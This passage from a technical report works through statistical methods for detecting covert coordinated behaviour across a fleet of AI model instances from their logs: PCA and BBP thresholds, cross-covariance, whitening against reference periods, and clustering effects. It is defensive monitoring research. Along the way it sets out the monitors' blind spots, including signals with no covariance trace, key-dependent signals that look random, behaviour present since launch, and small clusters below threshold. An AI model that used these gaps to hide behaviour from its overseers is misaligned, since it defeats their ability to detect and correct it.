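- The cross-covariance method uses only the covariances between a feature of one kind and a feature of the other, and looks for an outlier among the singular values of that matrix.

The noise in the two kinds of log is assumed to be independent, so it affects the cross-covariances only through sampling error, while a shared signal affects all of them systematically.

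Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2025), in *Better Together*, compare the three when one hidden score drives both tables. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the signal's strengths in the two tables, and γ₁ and γ₂ the tables' aspect ratios. The thresholds are

- separate PCA: θ₁ > √γ₁(1 + √γ₁), and likewise for the second table
- joint PCA: θ₁ + θ₂ > √(γ₁ + γ₂) · (1 + √(γ₁ + γ₂))
- cross-covariance, when γ₂ is much larger than γ₁: √(θ₁θ₂) > √(γ₂(γ₁ + √γ₁)).

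The separate threshold is higher than the usual √γ because Swain and colleagues simplify the problem by adding the signal directly to the noise covariance matrix. Their comparison of methods is more useful than the individual values.

For γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 20 and equal strengths, joint PCA needs θ = 12.8 in each table, while the cross-covariance needs only 6.3. Discarding data helps here because the second table, with 20 features per instance, has many chance correlations among its own features. In joint PCA the signal has to stand out against these correlations, whereas the cross-covariance leaves them out.

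This advantage applies more to recovering the signal than to detecting it. Swain and colleagues count a success only when the estimate captures part of the signal's direction in both tables. If the operator only wants to know whether a signal exists, PCA on the first table alone would detect it at θ = 2.

They also tried the methods on recordings of a Bengalese finch, using 304 pairs in which one type of syllable directly followed another. Each syllable's spectrogram had several thousand features. They estimated the main shared pattern from a tenth of the pairs and compared it with estimates from the other nine tenths. Separate PCA sometimes failed badly on the small samples. The joint and cross-covariance estimates always correlated above 0.5 with the larger-sample estimates, though the true pattern in these data is unknown.

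In a fleet, the two kinds of log would rarely reflect a hidden behaviour in exactly the same way. Mergny and Zdeborová (2026), in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, allow the scores in the two tables to have any correlation ρ. Put λᵢ = θᵢ/γᵢ and αᵢ = 1/γᵢ. Let τ be the positive solution of

1 − (α₁α₂ + α₁ + α₂)τ² − 2α₁α₂τ³ = 0,

and let r be the smaller solution of

1 − (λ₁ + λ₂ + ρ²λ₁λ₂)r + (1 − ρ²)λ₁λ₂r² = 0.

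The cross-covariance matrix has an outlier when r < τ.

Li found how far an efficient method can go. With sᵢ = θᵢ²/γᵢ, so that separate PCA needs s₁ or s₂ to exceed 1, Li's algorithm succeeds if either does or if

ρ²s₁/(1 − s₁ + ρ²s₁) + ρ²s₂/(1 − s₂ + ρ²s₂) > 1.

The algorithm computes a weighted sum of products of entries along closed loops that pass through both tables. Li also proves that low-degree polynomials fail when all three quantities are below 1. For two tables with equal s, the condition reduces to s > 1/(1 + ρ²).

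The next table applies these formulas to 5,000 instances with 500 features of each kind and a signal equally strong in both. The joint column comes from the BBP threshold. Placing the two sets of features side by side raises the signal strength to θ(1 + ρ) and the threshold to √(2γ).

| Correlation ρ | Separate PCA | Cross-covariance | Joint PCA | Li's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.267 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
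| 0.8 | 0.316 | 0.304 | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.298 | 0.283 |

When the tables have equal sizes and signal strengths, joint PCA is almost as good as the best known method, and it requires no new software. The cross-covariance beats separate PCA only when the correlation ρ exceeds about 0.76. When ρ is below about 0.41, joint PCA also does worse than separate PCA, because the extra columns add more noise than signal.

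Canonical correlation analysis, a standard method that whitens each table before computing the cross-covariance, performs even worse, needing θ = 0.71 at ρ = 0.8. Mergny and Zdeborová prove that whenever canonical correlation analysis produces an outlier in their model, the plain cross-covariance does too.

The cross-covariance is most useful when the signal is strong in one table and weak in the other. With θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8 in the same fleet, PCA on the second table reveals nothing about the signal, but the formulas of Mergny and Zdeborová predict that the cross-covariance estimate will have a squared overlap of 0.32 with that table's signal direction. An operator who has found a pattern in the timing of tool calls could use this method to get a first idea of what accompanies it in the messages.

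Keup and Zdeborová (2024), in *Optimal thresholds and algorithms for a model of multi-modal learning*, had already calculated the best possible gain for an example with two tables and a correlation of 0.8. Combining the tables allows recovery with a noise standard deviation of up to 1.13, compared with 1 for a single table. Li's formula gives the same figure. The improvement is modest, but it grows with the number of tables. Yang, Sen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models*, derive the threshold for any fixed number of correlated tables in the Wigner model. For L equally informative tables with correlation ρ, the condition is s > 1/(1 + (L − 1)ρ²). With five tables and ρ = 0.8, the signal in each can be 47% weaker than a single table would require.

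Li's original setting is also relevant to pooling over time. It has two tables with the same features but different instances, and the tables' signal directions are correlated. Two weeks of logs fit this description if the signal drifted between them. If the direction turned by 60 degrees, the correlation is 0.5 and the limit in this fleet is 0.283, while stacking the two weeks requires 0.298.

### Signals without a covariance trace

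All the PCA methods above, joint or separate, rely on the hidden behaviour changing the covariance matrix. Some kinds of coordination leave it unchanged.

Suppose three features each take the value +1 or −1, for example according to whether a log has an even or odd number of some event. Normally the three are independent and each value is equally likely. Under a hidden rule, their product is always +1, which leaves four equally likely combinations:

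| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each column still averages zero and has variance 1. For any two columns, the products of their entries are +1 twice and −1 twice, so their covariance is zero. The population covariance matrix is therefore the identity, just as it is without the rule. The signal strength θ is exactly zero, so adding more instances will not produce an outlier eigenvalue.

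An operator who suspected these three features could multiply their values in each log. If every instance followed the rule, ten logs would be enough, because ten products of +1 would occur by chance only once in 1,024 trials. Without that suspicion, the operator would have to test every set of three. With 500 features there are 20.7 million sets, and noise alone would raise the highest average product across 5,000 logs to about 0.08. If 5% of the instances followed the rule and the rest behaved normally, the true average would be 0.05, too small to distinguish from the highest chance results. Rules that involve more features would require searching even more sets.

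This limit does not directly apply to detectors that read a model's internal activations, because they use different data. For logs, even tests that use more than covariances can fail. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a signal that depends on a secret key can be designed so that no efficient test can distinguish it from randomness without the key.

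## When ordinary variation is uneven across features

Nearly all the thresholds so far assume that noise is equally strong in every direction. But in data from language models, a few directions carry much of the variance and the rest is spread across hundreds of progressively weaker ones, so the largest eigenvalue lies far above the Marchenko–Pastur edge even when there is no hidden signal.

### Measured spectra

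Researchers usually describe these spectra with a power law, in which the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−s). The spectrum is flat when s = 0, and the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when s = 1.

Most of the measurements are of activations. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters on web text and computed the covariance of the activations inside their feed-forward layers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to activations layer by layer, before and after training. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, studied larger models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters, but fitted the slope only over a middle range of ranks, such as the 100th to 200th eigenvalues.

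A monitor might use other kinds of data. In *More Than Efficiency*, Zuo and Khashabi (2026) computed the spectra of Sentence-T5 text embeddings of search queries from a standard set of benchmarks. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures the mean squared activation of each feature in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses the frequencies of tokens in text to derive a power law for a model's token embeddings, which consist of one vector for each item in its vocabulary.

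| Data | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, feed-forward layers | about 1.1 to 1.3 | Jha and Reagen |
| Activations, layer by layer | about 1.2 to 1.3 | *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* |
| Activations, middle ranks only | roughly 0.6 to 1.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, middle ranks | 1.03 to 1.27 | *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* |
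| Token embeddings | above 1 (derived, not measured) | *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* |
| Text embeddings, end of the spectrum | about 83 | Zuo and Khashabi |

The figure of 83 is not comparable with the others. Zuo and Khashabi used a fitting procedure to choose where the tail begins, with a minimum length of ten eigenvalues, and the law fits that tail well (average R² of 0.971). But if the same law held from the first eigenvalue on, the second would be about 10²⁵ times smaller than the first. The fit shows that the last few directions of these embeddings have almost no variance.

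An exponent of 1.2 already concentrates most of the variance in a small fraction of the directions. Jha and Reagen calculate that in an ideal power law with this exponent and 2,048 dimensions, the first direction would carry 22% of the variance and the top tenth of the directions 86%. In their 130-million-parameter model with feed-forward layers 3,072 units wide, the variance was about as concentrated as if 25 equally strong directions carried all of it.

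The exponent also depends on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues found systematically different activation spectra in training runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly. As that network learns, the local exponent first rises and then falls, and one spectrum can have up to four different exponents at different ranks. They saw similar changes in simulations of nonlinear networks. So an operator can't take the baseline covariance from a paper or from another version of the model.

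Each row in these measurements is a single token or short query. Log vectors that average embeddings over thousands of tokens could have a flatter or steeper spectrum, so the operator would have to measure it.

### Dominant directions

Language researchers call the concentration of variance in a few directions anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual symptom, which is that token or sentence vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors.

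Part of this comes from a large average vector that all the texts share, which centring removes. The rest is in the top principal components and remains after centring. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) cites a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that the top components of word embeddings mainly encode word frequency. If the same holds for a fleet's embeddings, the top eigenvalue will tend to reflect differences in vocabulary between instances, for example because some write code and others write letters.

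Anisotropy varies widely between models. Shravan compared the token tables of six models, ranging from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a defect. It distorts comparisons between texts, but Bernas and colleagues cite work suggesting that it may be inherent in self-attention, which these models use to combine information from different tokens. Either way, it is part of the normal behaviour that a monitor observes.

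Scaling each feature to variance 1 does little to reduce a dominant direction of ordinary variation, because such a direction usually combines many features. Those features remain correlated after scaling, so the covariance matrix still has a large eigenvalue.

### The threshold for an uneven baseline

Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, extended the spiked model to any baseline covariance whose eigenvalues stay bounded as the table grows. Let H be the distribution of the baseline eigenvalues, so that an integral over H is an average over the baseline's directions. Suppose a signal creates a population eigenvalue α that is not among them. It produces an outlier only if

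γ ∫ t²/(α − t)² dH(t) < 1.

The outlier then lies at

ψ(α) = α · [1 + γ ∫ t/(α − t) dH(t)].

The condition comes from the slope of ψ, which equals 1 minus the left-hand side. While the slope is positive, a weaker signal gives a sample eigenvalue closer to the bulk. When α gets close enough to the baseline eigenvalues, the slope reaches zero, and ψ(α) is then at the bulk edge. If the signal weakens further, its sample eigenvalue stays at the edge.

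A flat baseline has t = 1 in every direction, so the condition becomes γ/(α − 1)² < 1. For a signal that adds variance, this means α > 1 + √γ. Since α = 1 + θ, this is the familiar condition θ > √γ. The formula for ψ reduces to (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

For an uneven example, take 5,000 instances and 500 features, so that γ = 0.1. Let 50 directions have an ordinary variance of 10 and the other 450 a variance of 1. The condition is then

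1/(α − 10)² + 0.09/(α − 1)² < 1.

This holds when α is between 1.30 and 9.0 or above 11.0. The sample eigenvalues of pure noise fill two separate ranges, from 0.48 to 1.68 and from 8.2 to 12.2.

Suppose the signal lies in the quiet directions. An alarm on the top eigenvalue won't go off until the signal has multiplied the variance along its direction by 11. But a 30% increase in that variance is enough for an outlier to form in the gap, where an operator who also watches the gap could detect it. With a 50% increase, the signal's eigenvalue converges to 1.75, just inside the gap. It is the 51st largest, so a monitor that looks at only the top few would miss it.

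If α is between 9 and 11, the signal's eigenvalue doesn't stand out from the others in the upper range. An operator could still detect it by counting, because the number of sample eigenvalues above the gap matches the number of population eigenvalues there. An operator who knows that there should be 50 would count 51.

Such gaps exist only when the baseline eigenvalues form separate groups and the fleet is large enough. In Bai and Yao's example, γ = 0.3 and equal numbers of directions have variances 1, 4 and 10. The noise from the directions with variances 4 and 10 merges into a single range from 1.67 to 18.0, so a signal with α = 7 produces no outlier. With 15 times as many instances (γ = 0.02), a gap opens and a signal with any α between about 4.3 and 9.2 produces an outlier.

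### Alarms on power-law data

Eigenvalues that follow a power law have no such gap in the middle. Suppose the same fleet, with 5,000 instances and 500 features, has baseline eigenvalues that fall with an exponent of 1.2 and average 1. The three largest are then about 120, 52 and 32, and about 34 of the 500 exceed 1.73, the Marchenko–Pastur edge for this fleet.

An alarm set near that edge would therefore fire at every check, whether or not there was a hidden signal, because it tests whether all directions have the same variance. They never do, and they didn't in Johnstone's speech recordings.

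Removing the strongest directions first, as Mu and Viswanath proposed for word embeddings, does not solve the problem. After the top ten are removed, the next eigenvalue is still 16 times the average of those that remain. Removal also deletes any signal that lies in those ten directions.

Raising the alarm level above the usual top eigenvalue doesn't help either. The 100th direction has an ordinary variance of 0.48, so a signal confined to it would have to add about 120, roughly 250 times as much, before that direction had the largest variance.

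*Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (Fleig, 2026) provides a null distribution for such data. In this model, each log vector is a random mixture of many harmless factors whose variances follow a power law, plus noise of equal strength in every feature. The theory predicts the shape of the eigenvalue bulk, the position of each isolated eigenvalue above it, and how much those isolated eigenvalues scatter. An eigenvalue further from its predicted position than this scatter allows is evidence of something beyond the power law.

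The BBP threshold does not apply here because it assumes spikes of fixed strength over a bounded baseline, whereas in Fleig's model the leading population eigenvalues keep growing as the operator adds features. In a noiseless simulation with 400 features, 800 samples and 300 factors, an exponent of 1.5 gave 13 isolated eigenvalues with no hidden signal present. The theory predicted their average positions over 400 simulated datasets to within a few standard errors. It also predicted their scatter accurately, except for those nearest the bulk, which varied more than predicted. Fleig leaves the region where the isolated eigenvalues merge into the bulk as an open problem.

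For an eigenvalue far above the bulk, the model without noise implies a relative standard deviation of about √(2/p + 2/n). In the fleet of 5,000 this is 6.6%, so the top eigenvalue should be near 120, with a standard deviation of about 8. An unexpected eigenvalue at 80 would stand out clearly from its neighbours at 120 and 52, but the faint signals that pooling is meant to find would not.

The prediction also depends heavily on the exponent. Over Jha and Reagen's reported range of 1.1 to 1.3, the expected top eigenvalue rises from 96 to 146, a difference about six times the scatter. Fleig has not yet compared the model with real data and expects the slope to drift with rank in many datasets, as Nakamuta and Teramae's theory also predicts. The noise may also be uneven. For now, the model is better suited to explaining why a large eigenvalue need not be alarming than to setting an alarm level.

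### Whitening with a reference period

If the operator has logs from an earlier period free of the signal, they can use them to whiten new data instead of assuming a shape for the baseline. The operator computes the covariance matrix of the reference logs, expresses each new log vector in terms of the matrix's eigenvectors, and divides each coordinate by the square root of the matching eigenvalue. Provided the reference covariance is exact, ordinary variation then has variance 1 in every direction, and the Marchenko–Pastur and BBP results apply again.

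As with scaling, the reference logs must be separate from the logs under test. Whitening this week's logs with their own covariance would make every sample eigenvalue equal 1.

After whitening, detection depends on how much variance a signal adds relative to the ordinary variance along its direction. In the power-law example, a signal in the 100th direction needs to add a variance of only 0.15 to reach the threshold, compared with about 120 when the alarm uses the raw top eigenvalue.

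But whitening makes signals in the loud directions harder to find. The next table shows how much variance a signal must add to be detected in each case. It uses the earlier baseline of 50 loud directions and 450 quiet ones, which is assumed to be known exactly.

| Where the signal lies | Raw data, top eigenvalue | Raw data, gap | Whitened data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet directions | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
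| Spread evenly over all directions | 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Loud directions | 1.0 | no outlier | 3.2 |

In the raw data, almost all the noise that can hide a signal in the loud directions comes from those 50 directions, whose aspect ratio is only 0.01. Whitening brings the other 450 up to the same level, so they act as useless features. An operator who knows which directions are loud could avoid this by analysing the two groups separately, which gives thresholds of 1.0 for the loud directions and 0.30 for the rest.

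The power-law example shows the same effect. Along its first direction, a signal would have to add 38 to the variance to be visible after whitening. The operator could instead track the variance along that direction from week to week. With 5,000 instances, each weekly estimate has a standard error of about 2.4, so a change of 10 between two weeks would be about three times the standard error of the difference.

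Whitening is also fragile in the lowest-variance directions, where it divides by very small numbers. Near the 700th eigenvalue, an exponent of 83 means that the variance falls by about 69% over ten ranks. In directions with so little variance, a new version of the embedding software or a change in rounding could look like a strong signal. Dropping the lowest-variance directions before whitening is safer, but risks losing a signal that lies there.

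### The price of an estimated baseline

Estimating the baseline from a finite number of logs raises the threshold, as in the earlier example with 5,000 instances. Johnstone and Onatski compare two Gaussian samples using the eigenvalues of E⁻¹H, where H is the covariance matrix of the new logs and E is that of the reference logs. Statisticians call E⁻¹H an F-matrix because it extends the F-test's ratio of two variances to many features.

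Let γ₁ be the number of features divided by the number of new instances, and γ₂ the same ratio for the reference period. The detection threshold is

(ρ + γ₂)/(1 − γ₂), with ρ = √(γ₁ + γ₂ − γ₁γ₂).

Signal strength here is relative to the true baseline variance along the signal's direction. As the reference period grows, γ₂ goes to zero and the threshold returns to √γ₁.

With 500 features and 50,000 instances in each period, both ratios are 0.01. A known baseline would give a threshold of 0.10. With the estimated baseline, ρ is 0.141 and the threshold is 0.153, about 50% higher. The operator would need about 110,000 instances in each period to bring the threshold back to 0.10.

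The alarm level also has to rise, because noise alone now produces eigenvalues up to ((1 + ρ)/(1 − γ₂))², or 1.33, which is above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 1.21. An operator who whitened the logs and then treated the baseline as exact would again get a false alarm at every check.

A larger new sample can't make up for a small reference, because the threshold falls only to √γ₂/(1 − √γ₂) as the number of new instances grows without limit. The table shows both thresholds for 500 features.

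| Reference instances | Threshold with 5,000 new instances | Threshold with unlimited new instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.48 | 2.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 50,000 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 500,000 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With a reference period ten times as large as the new sample, the threshold is within 9% of its value for a known baseline, so a longer period would help little. As the number of reference instances falls towards the number of features, the threshold grows without limit. With fewer reference instances than features, the matrix E has no inverse and the method fails. This is a serious restriction for text embeddings, which often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The operator can reduce the number of features first, but must choose the features without looking at the logs under test.

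### A signal already present in the reference period

Johnstone and Onatski's comparison tests whether two periods have the same covariance, so it can't detect a signal that is equally strong in both. If the signal has strength θ₀ in the reference period and θ₁ now, the strength that remains after whitening is

(θ₁ − θ₀)/(1 + θ₀).

In the fleet with 50,000 instances per period, suppose θ₀ is 0.5 and the signal has since grown to 0.7. That would be more than four times the threshold of 0.153 if the reference were clean, but with this reference the remaining strength is 0.13, which is below the threshold. The signal has to grow to about 0.73 before it produces an outlier.

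If the behaviour stops instead, the variance along its direction falls to two thirds of its reference value, which produces an unusually small eigenvalue. The operator would detect this by checking the smallest eigenvalues or by swapping the two periods and repeating the test.

A long reference period limits how much a short burst within it can mask later ones. If the signal has a strength of 0.5 in one of ten reference weeks and is absent from the rest, θ₀ is 0.05, and a new burst of the same strength still has a strength of 0.43 after whitening. A long period also gives a better estimate of the baseline, as long as the model and its work stay the same throughout. Once the company updates the model, data from the older weeks reflect a different baseline.

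The hardest case is a behaviour that has been in the fleet since launch. Every available reference period contains it, and the raw covariance cannot reveal it because an uneven baseline with a signal added is indistinguishable from a different uneven baseline. Logs from another model are a poor substitute for a reference period. Liu and colleagues found that changing the batch size was enough to alter the activation spectrum at equal loss, so two models would probably differ in many directions, and the operator could not tell which difference came from the behaviour. To find it, an operator needs information from outside the covariance matrix, such as logs from controlled test runs in which the behaviour is not expected to occur.

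## When instances share causes other than a hidden signal

Whitening removes correlations between features but not between instances, which the plain model assumes are uncorrelated. Copies of one AI model share weights, system prompts, tools and updates, and they react to the same events. Any of these can be a common cause, meaning something harmless that makes many instances change together.

A shared cause that shifts many instances along one direction produces a real but harmless outlier eigenvalue. When many unrelated causes each link a small group of instances, no direction stands out, but the bulk of the eigenvalue distribution widens as if the fleet had fewer instances.

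### A harmless outlier

Suppose that 30% of a fleet of 5,000 instances, each measured on 500 features, receive a new system prompt that shifts their log vectors by two noise standard deviations along one direction. If the shift is spread evenly across the features, each feature moves by only 0.09 standard deviations. After centring, the signal strength is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.84, so the top eigenvalue converges to 2.06, well above the 1% alarm level of 1.747.

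A covert behaviour with the same participation and shift as another shared cause would produce the same eigenvalue, and collecting more logs would not help the operator tell them apart.

### Clustered instances

The second effect is clearest in the extreme case where every log appears in the table ten times. The table then has ten times as many rows but no more information, and its bulk edge is the same as without the duplicates. Partial dependence between logs causes a weaker version of this effect.

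Suppose a fleet of 10,000 instances, with 1,000 features each, serves 1,000 customers with ten instances each. Instances serving the same customer share a prompt and a set of tools, which account for half the variance of every feature, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. There is no hidden signal, and the differences between customers follow no common pattern.

Fan, Johnstone and Sun (2018), in *Spiked covariances and principal components analysis in high-dimensional random effects models*, study data of this kind, with pairs of twins as their first example. Each observation is the sum of a general mean, a random vector common to the group and a random vector for the individual. For such data, the Marchenko–Pastur equation puts the bulk edge at the smallest value of

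1/u + average of t/(1 − γtu)

for u between 0 and the point where a denominator first reaches zero. Here t runs over the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between rows. In this fleet, a tenth of them equal 5.5 and the rest equal 0.5, which gives an edge of 2.67. With independent rows, every t is 1 and the edge is the usual 1.73, so an alarm set there would go off at every check.

Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (J − 1)r, where J is the group size and r the correlation within groups. Here the design effect is 5.5, so 10,000 instances count as 1,818 independent ones. That figure is exact for the variance of an average but not for eigenvalues. About 2,480 independent instances would produce the edge of 2.67, whereas 1,818 would put it at 3.03. An operator who relied on the design effect would set the alarm threshold too high and miss some signals.

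The detection threshold changes by yet another amount. The next table gives the signal strength θ at which an outlier first appears, based on an extension of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's argument to correlated rows.

| How the signal varies | Independent instances | Clustered, one pooled PCA | Clustered, each level separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in a group have the same score | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
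| Every instance has its own score | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the first entry comes from PCA on the group averages, and the second from PCA on each instance's deviation from its group's average. When every instance has its own score, clustering triples the threshold for an operator who pools all instances, as if the fleet had only about 1,070 instances. But if the operator knows the groups and subtracts their averages, the threshold falls to 0.17, lower than in a fleet with no clustering, because the subtraction removes half the noise. A record of which instances share a customer, a prompt or a software version is therefore very useful.

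Variation at one level can distort the estimate for another. Fan and colleagues simulated 300 groups of two individuals, with 300 features, in which the groups differed along a single direction. Individuals varied much more strongly along another direction, 60 degrees away. The standard estimate of the group covariance had several outlier eigenvalues instead of one, and its top eigenvector tilted towards the individual direction. They call this aliasing. In a fleet, it could make ordinary variation between instances look like a pattern between customers. They also give an estimator that removes the tilt, although high-dimensional noise still makes the estimated direction inexact.

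### Shared seeds and prompts in model answers

Ali (2026) ran almost exactly this test on language-model outputs in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali asked small open-weight models the same benchmark questions many times and looked for groups of questions that a model got right or wrong together. If a model's knowledge is fixed, each question has the same chance of a correct answer on every pass through the benchmark. Knowledge therefore can't explain why a model gets two questions right together on some passes and wrong together on others, so any such link must come from something the questions share within a pass.

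Ali recorded the results in a correctness matrix with a row for each pass and a column for each question, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Ali kept only the questions that the model answered correctly on 5% to 95% of passes, then compared the eigenvalues of the columns' correlation matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur edge. For Llama-3-8B, with 173 questions and 100 passes, γ is 1.73 and the edge is 5.36. Because the entries are far from Gaussian, Ali also compared each result with 1,000 simulated tables of independent answers that had the same pass rates.

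In 12 runs, every answer had its own random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's random choices. None of these runs had an eigenvalue above the edge, and their top eigenvalues all lay within the middle 90% of the simulations. In three other runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a prompt with five worked examples, and all three had clear outliers. The table shows these three runs and two of the independent ones.

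| Run | Questions | Edge | Top eigenvalue | Number above edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, independent | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

The shared seed produced the largest outlier relative to its edge, though it seems the most harmless of the causes. At each step, the sampler draws one random number for every possible token, divides each token's probability by its number and emits the token with the largest result. With a shared seed, the same random numbers apply to every question in the pass. If the number for the letter B happens to be small, the model chooses B more often, so it does better on questions whose answer is B and worse on the others. The correct letter explained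 73% of the variance in the top eigenvector's entries.

Each answer on its own still followed the model's usual distribution. The total number of correct answers per pass also varied no more than chance predicts, because the gains and losses cancelled out. A monitor that tracked accuracy would have missed the effect, but the covariance test detected it easily.

The shared prompts affected the two models differently. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its passes agreed more when they shared an example. Because the same kind of common cause can leave a different pattern in each model, an operator can't rely on a catalogue of known harmless patterns.

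To measure the test's power, Ali simulated tables in which a hidden number, drawn once per pass, shifted the answers to a chosen set of questions towards right or wrong. The latent correlation is the resulting correlation between the continuous scores that determine the answers. The right-or-wrong entries correlate about half as strongly. If the entries for k affected questions have correlation κ, the signal strength is (k − 1)κ, which can be compared with the threshold √γ.

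| Questions affected | Latent correlation | Signal strength θ | Threshold | Ratio | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 of 173 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 1.32 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 43 of 43 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 9 of 43 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 23–24% |
| 9 of 173 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 0.6 | 11–12% |

The detection rates fall in the order the theory predicts. In the first two rows, the correlation between any two columns is about 0.025, a quarter of the random error of a single correlation estimated from 100 passes. With 173 questions, the test detected the signal every time. With 43 questions, the signal is 60% above the threshold, but the test detected it less than half the time because the transition is much more gradual with 100 passes than with several thousand.

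Pairs of questions in the cluster are more strongly correlated, but the cluster includes only nine of the 173 questions, so it lies below the detection threshold. It would take about 270 passes just to reach that threshold. With no signal, the test gave a false alarm in 4.6% and 8.3% of the simulations at the two table sizes, so a detection rate of 11% is barely better than chance.

Ali's 12 clean runs are therefore good evidence against a weak influence spread over many questions, at least where the tables were large, but poor evidence against a small cluster. They are encouraging for monitoring because they show that independently seeded answers from one model can match the simple noise theory. But the models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, most answers were a single letter, and the matrix recorded only whether each answer was right. An agent's log covers hours of work and many more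 kinds of behaviour, and its features are much more likely to share causes.

### How similar are a model's outputs?

Researchers disagree about how much similarity in free text needs an explanation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' responses to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

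Random pairs of responses, which usually answered different requests, had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a stricter comparison on responses from 43 of the same models. They paired responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request, such as one describing time as a river and one describing it as a thief. They identified the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text.

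| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 32% |

Most of the similarity thus comes from answering the same request in the same language and register. Some effect remains, because in one of the original experiments 61% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But whether that effect looks overwhelming or moderate depends on the choice of null distribution.

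They also disputed the claim that the metaphors about time form two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The river appeared in 90% of the original responses and weaving in only 3%, followed by many rarer metaphors. In their own data, two principal components captured 25–41% of the variance, and it took 60 to 110 components to capture 90%, so a plot of two components leaves out most of the structure.

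Neither study had a human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied one from a public collection of conversations in which several volunteers had answered the same prompts. It compared their answers with those of 23 open-weight models on 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. Different models gave more similar answers than different people did in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true.

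The human baseline is limited, with only about three answers per prompt, and the models' responses were about four times as long. But the gap between one model and several people hardly changed when Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters, and it also appeared when they measured shared strings of letters instead of using embeddings. So the homogeneity is real, though much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

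For unit-length embeddings, one minus the average similarity is the total variance left after centring. By that measure, repeated answers from one model vary about 42% as much as answers from different people (0.143 against 0.343). Centring removes whatever all the responses share, so high similarity causes trouble mainly when groups of instances work on different requests and each group has its own average.

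Published figures give a rough idea of how strong this clustering could be. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different requests. Once the overall average is removed, about 78% of the variance lies between requests. If ten instances worked on each request, the design effect would be about 8, so an average over 10,000 instances would be only as precise as one over 1,250 independent instances. The exact figure depends on how varied the fleet's tasks are, but the clustering would be stronger than in the worked example above.

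Small changes in prompt wording also alter the covariance. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the pooled responses spread over about 120 effective dimensions instead of 44. An edit to a system prompt could therefore make data from an earlier reference period useless for whitening, even if no instance has adopted a hidden behaviour.

### Coincident errors and spontaneous agreement

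Different models also share causes of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

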